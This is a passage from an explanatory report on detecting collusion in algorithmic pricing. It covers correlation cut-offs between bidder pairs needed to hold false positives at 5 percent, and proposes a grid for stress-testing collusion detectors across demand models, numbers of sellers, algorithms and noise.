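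Honest pairs of bidders were so strongly correlated that keeping the false-positive rate at 5 percent required a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.81. If honest bidders were independent, any correlation between them would be sampling error, and a long record would justify a cut-off close to zero. The cut-offs needed were 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require for pairs with 20,000 auctions in common.

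More data didn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues compared small samples of auctions with samples 30 times as large for 55 pairs with long shared records. The 95th percentile of the pairs' correlations fell only slightly, from 0.910 to 0.893. In shuffled data, where only chance could produce a correlation, it fell from 0.153 to 0.028.

The required cut-off ranges from 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs count as honest competitors. One operator may lawfully bid under several identities, and removing the known cases gives 0.81. Also removing pairs that bid at nearly the same time gives 0.50, but some of those may be real competitors. Nobody has verified that the remaining pairs are honest, and undiscovered collusion among them would make the required cut-off look too high. The exact figures may not apply to shops or petrol stations, but sellers there also respond to shared shocks that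 an authority can't fully observe.

Xu and colleagues also find that some coordination leaves no trace in any single seller's prices, so tests that examine sellers one at a time can miss it.

### A test grid

The grid below draws on the studies, but none of them proposes it, and nobody seems to have run a collusion detector through all of it. An auditor would build the detector and set its cut-off under the starting conditions, then leave the cut-off unchanged while varying the conditions one at a time and then in combination. Every simulated market needs two labels, one for the outcome and one for whether a price cut is profitable.

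| | Starting condition | Conditions to test | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand model | Logit demand with two similar products | Linear demand; identical products; limited stock | Whether the competitive and monopoly prices are right for the new market |
| Number of sellers | Two | One, three and four | Whether the detector flags a lone seller, and whether low profits hide prices above the monopoly level |
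| Algorithm | Q-learning with memory | Q-learning without memory; neural networks; language models; rematched sellers | Whether the detector responds to enforcement or only to one algorithm's habits |
| Noise | Fixed demand and costs | Random demand; changing costs; sellers that keep experimenting | Whether the false-positive rate stays at its target among competing sellers |
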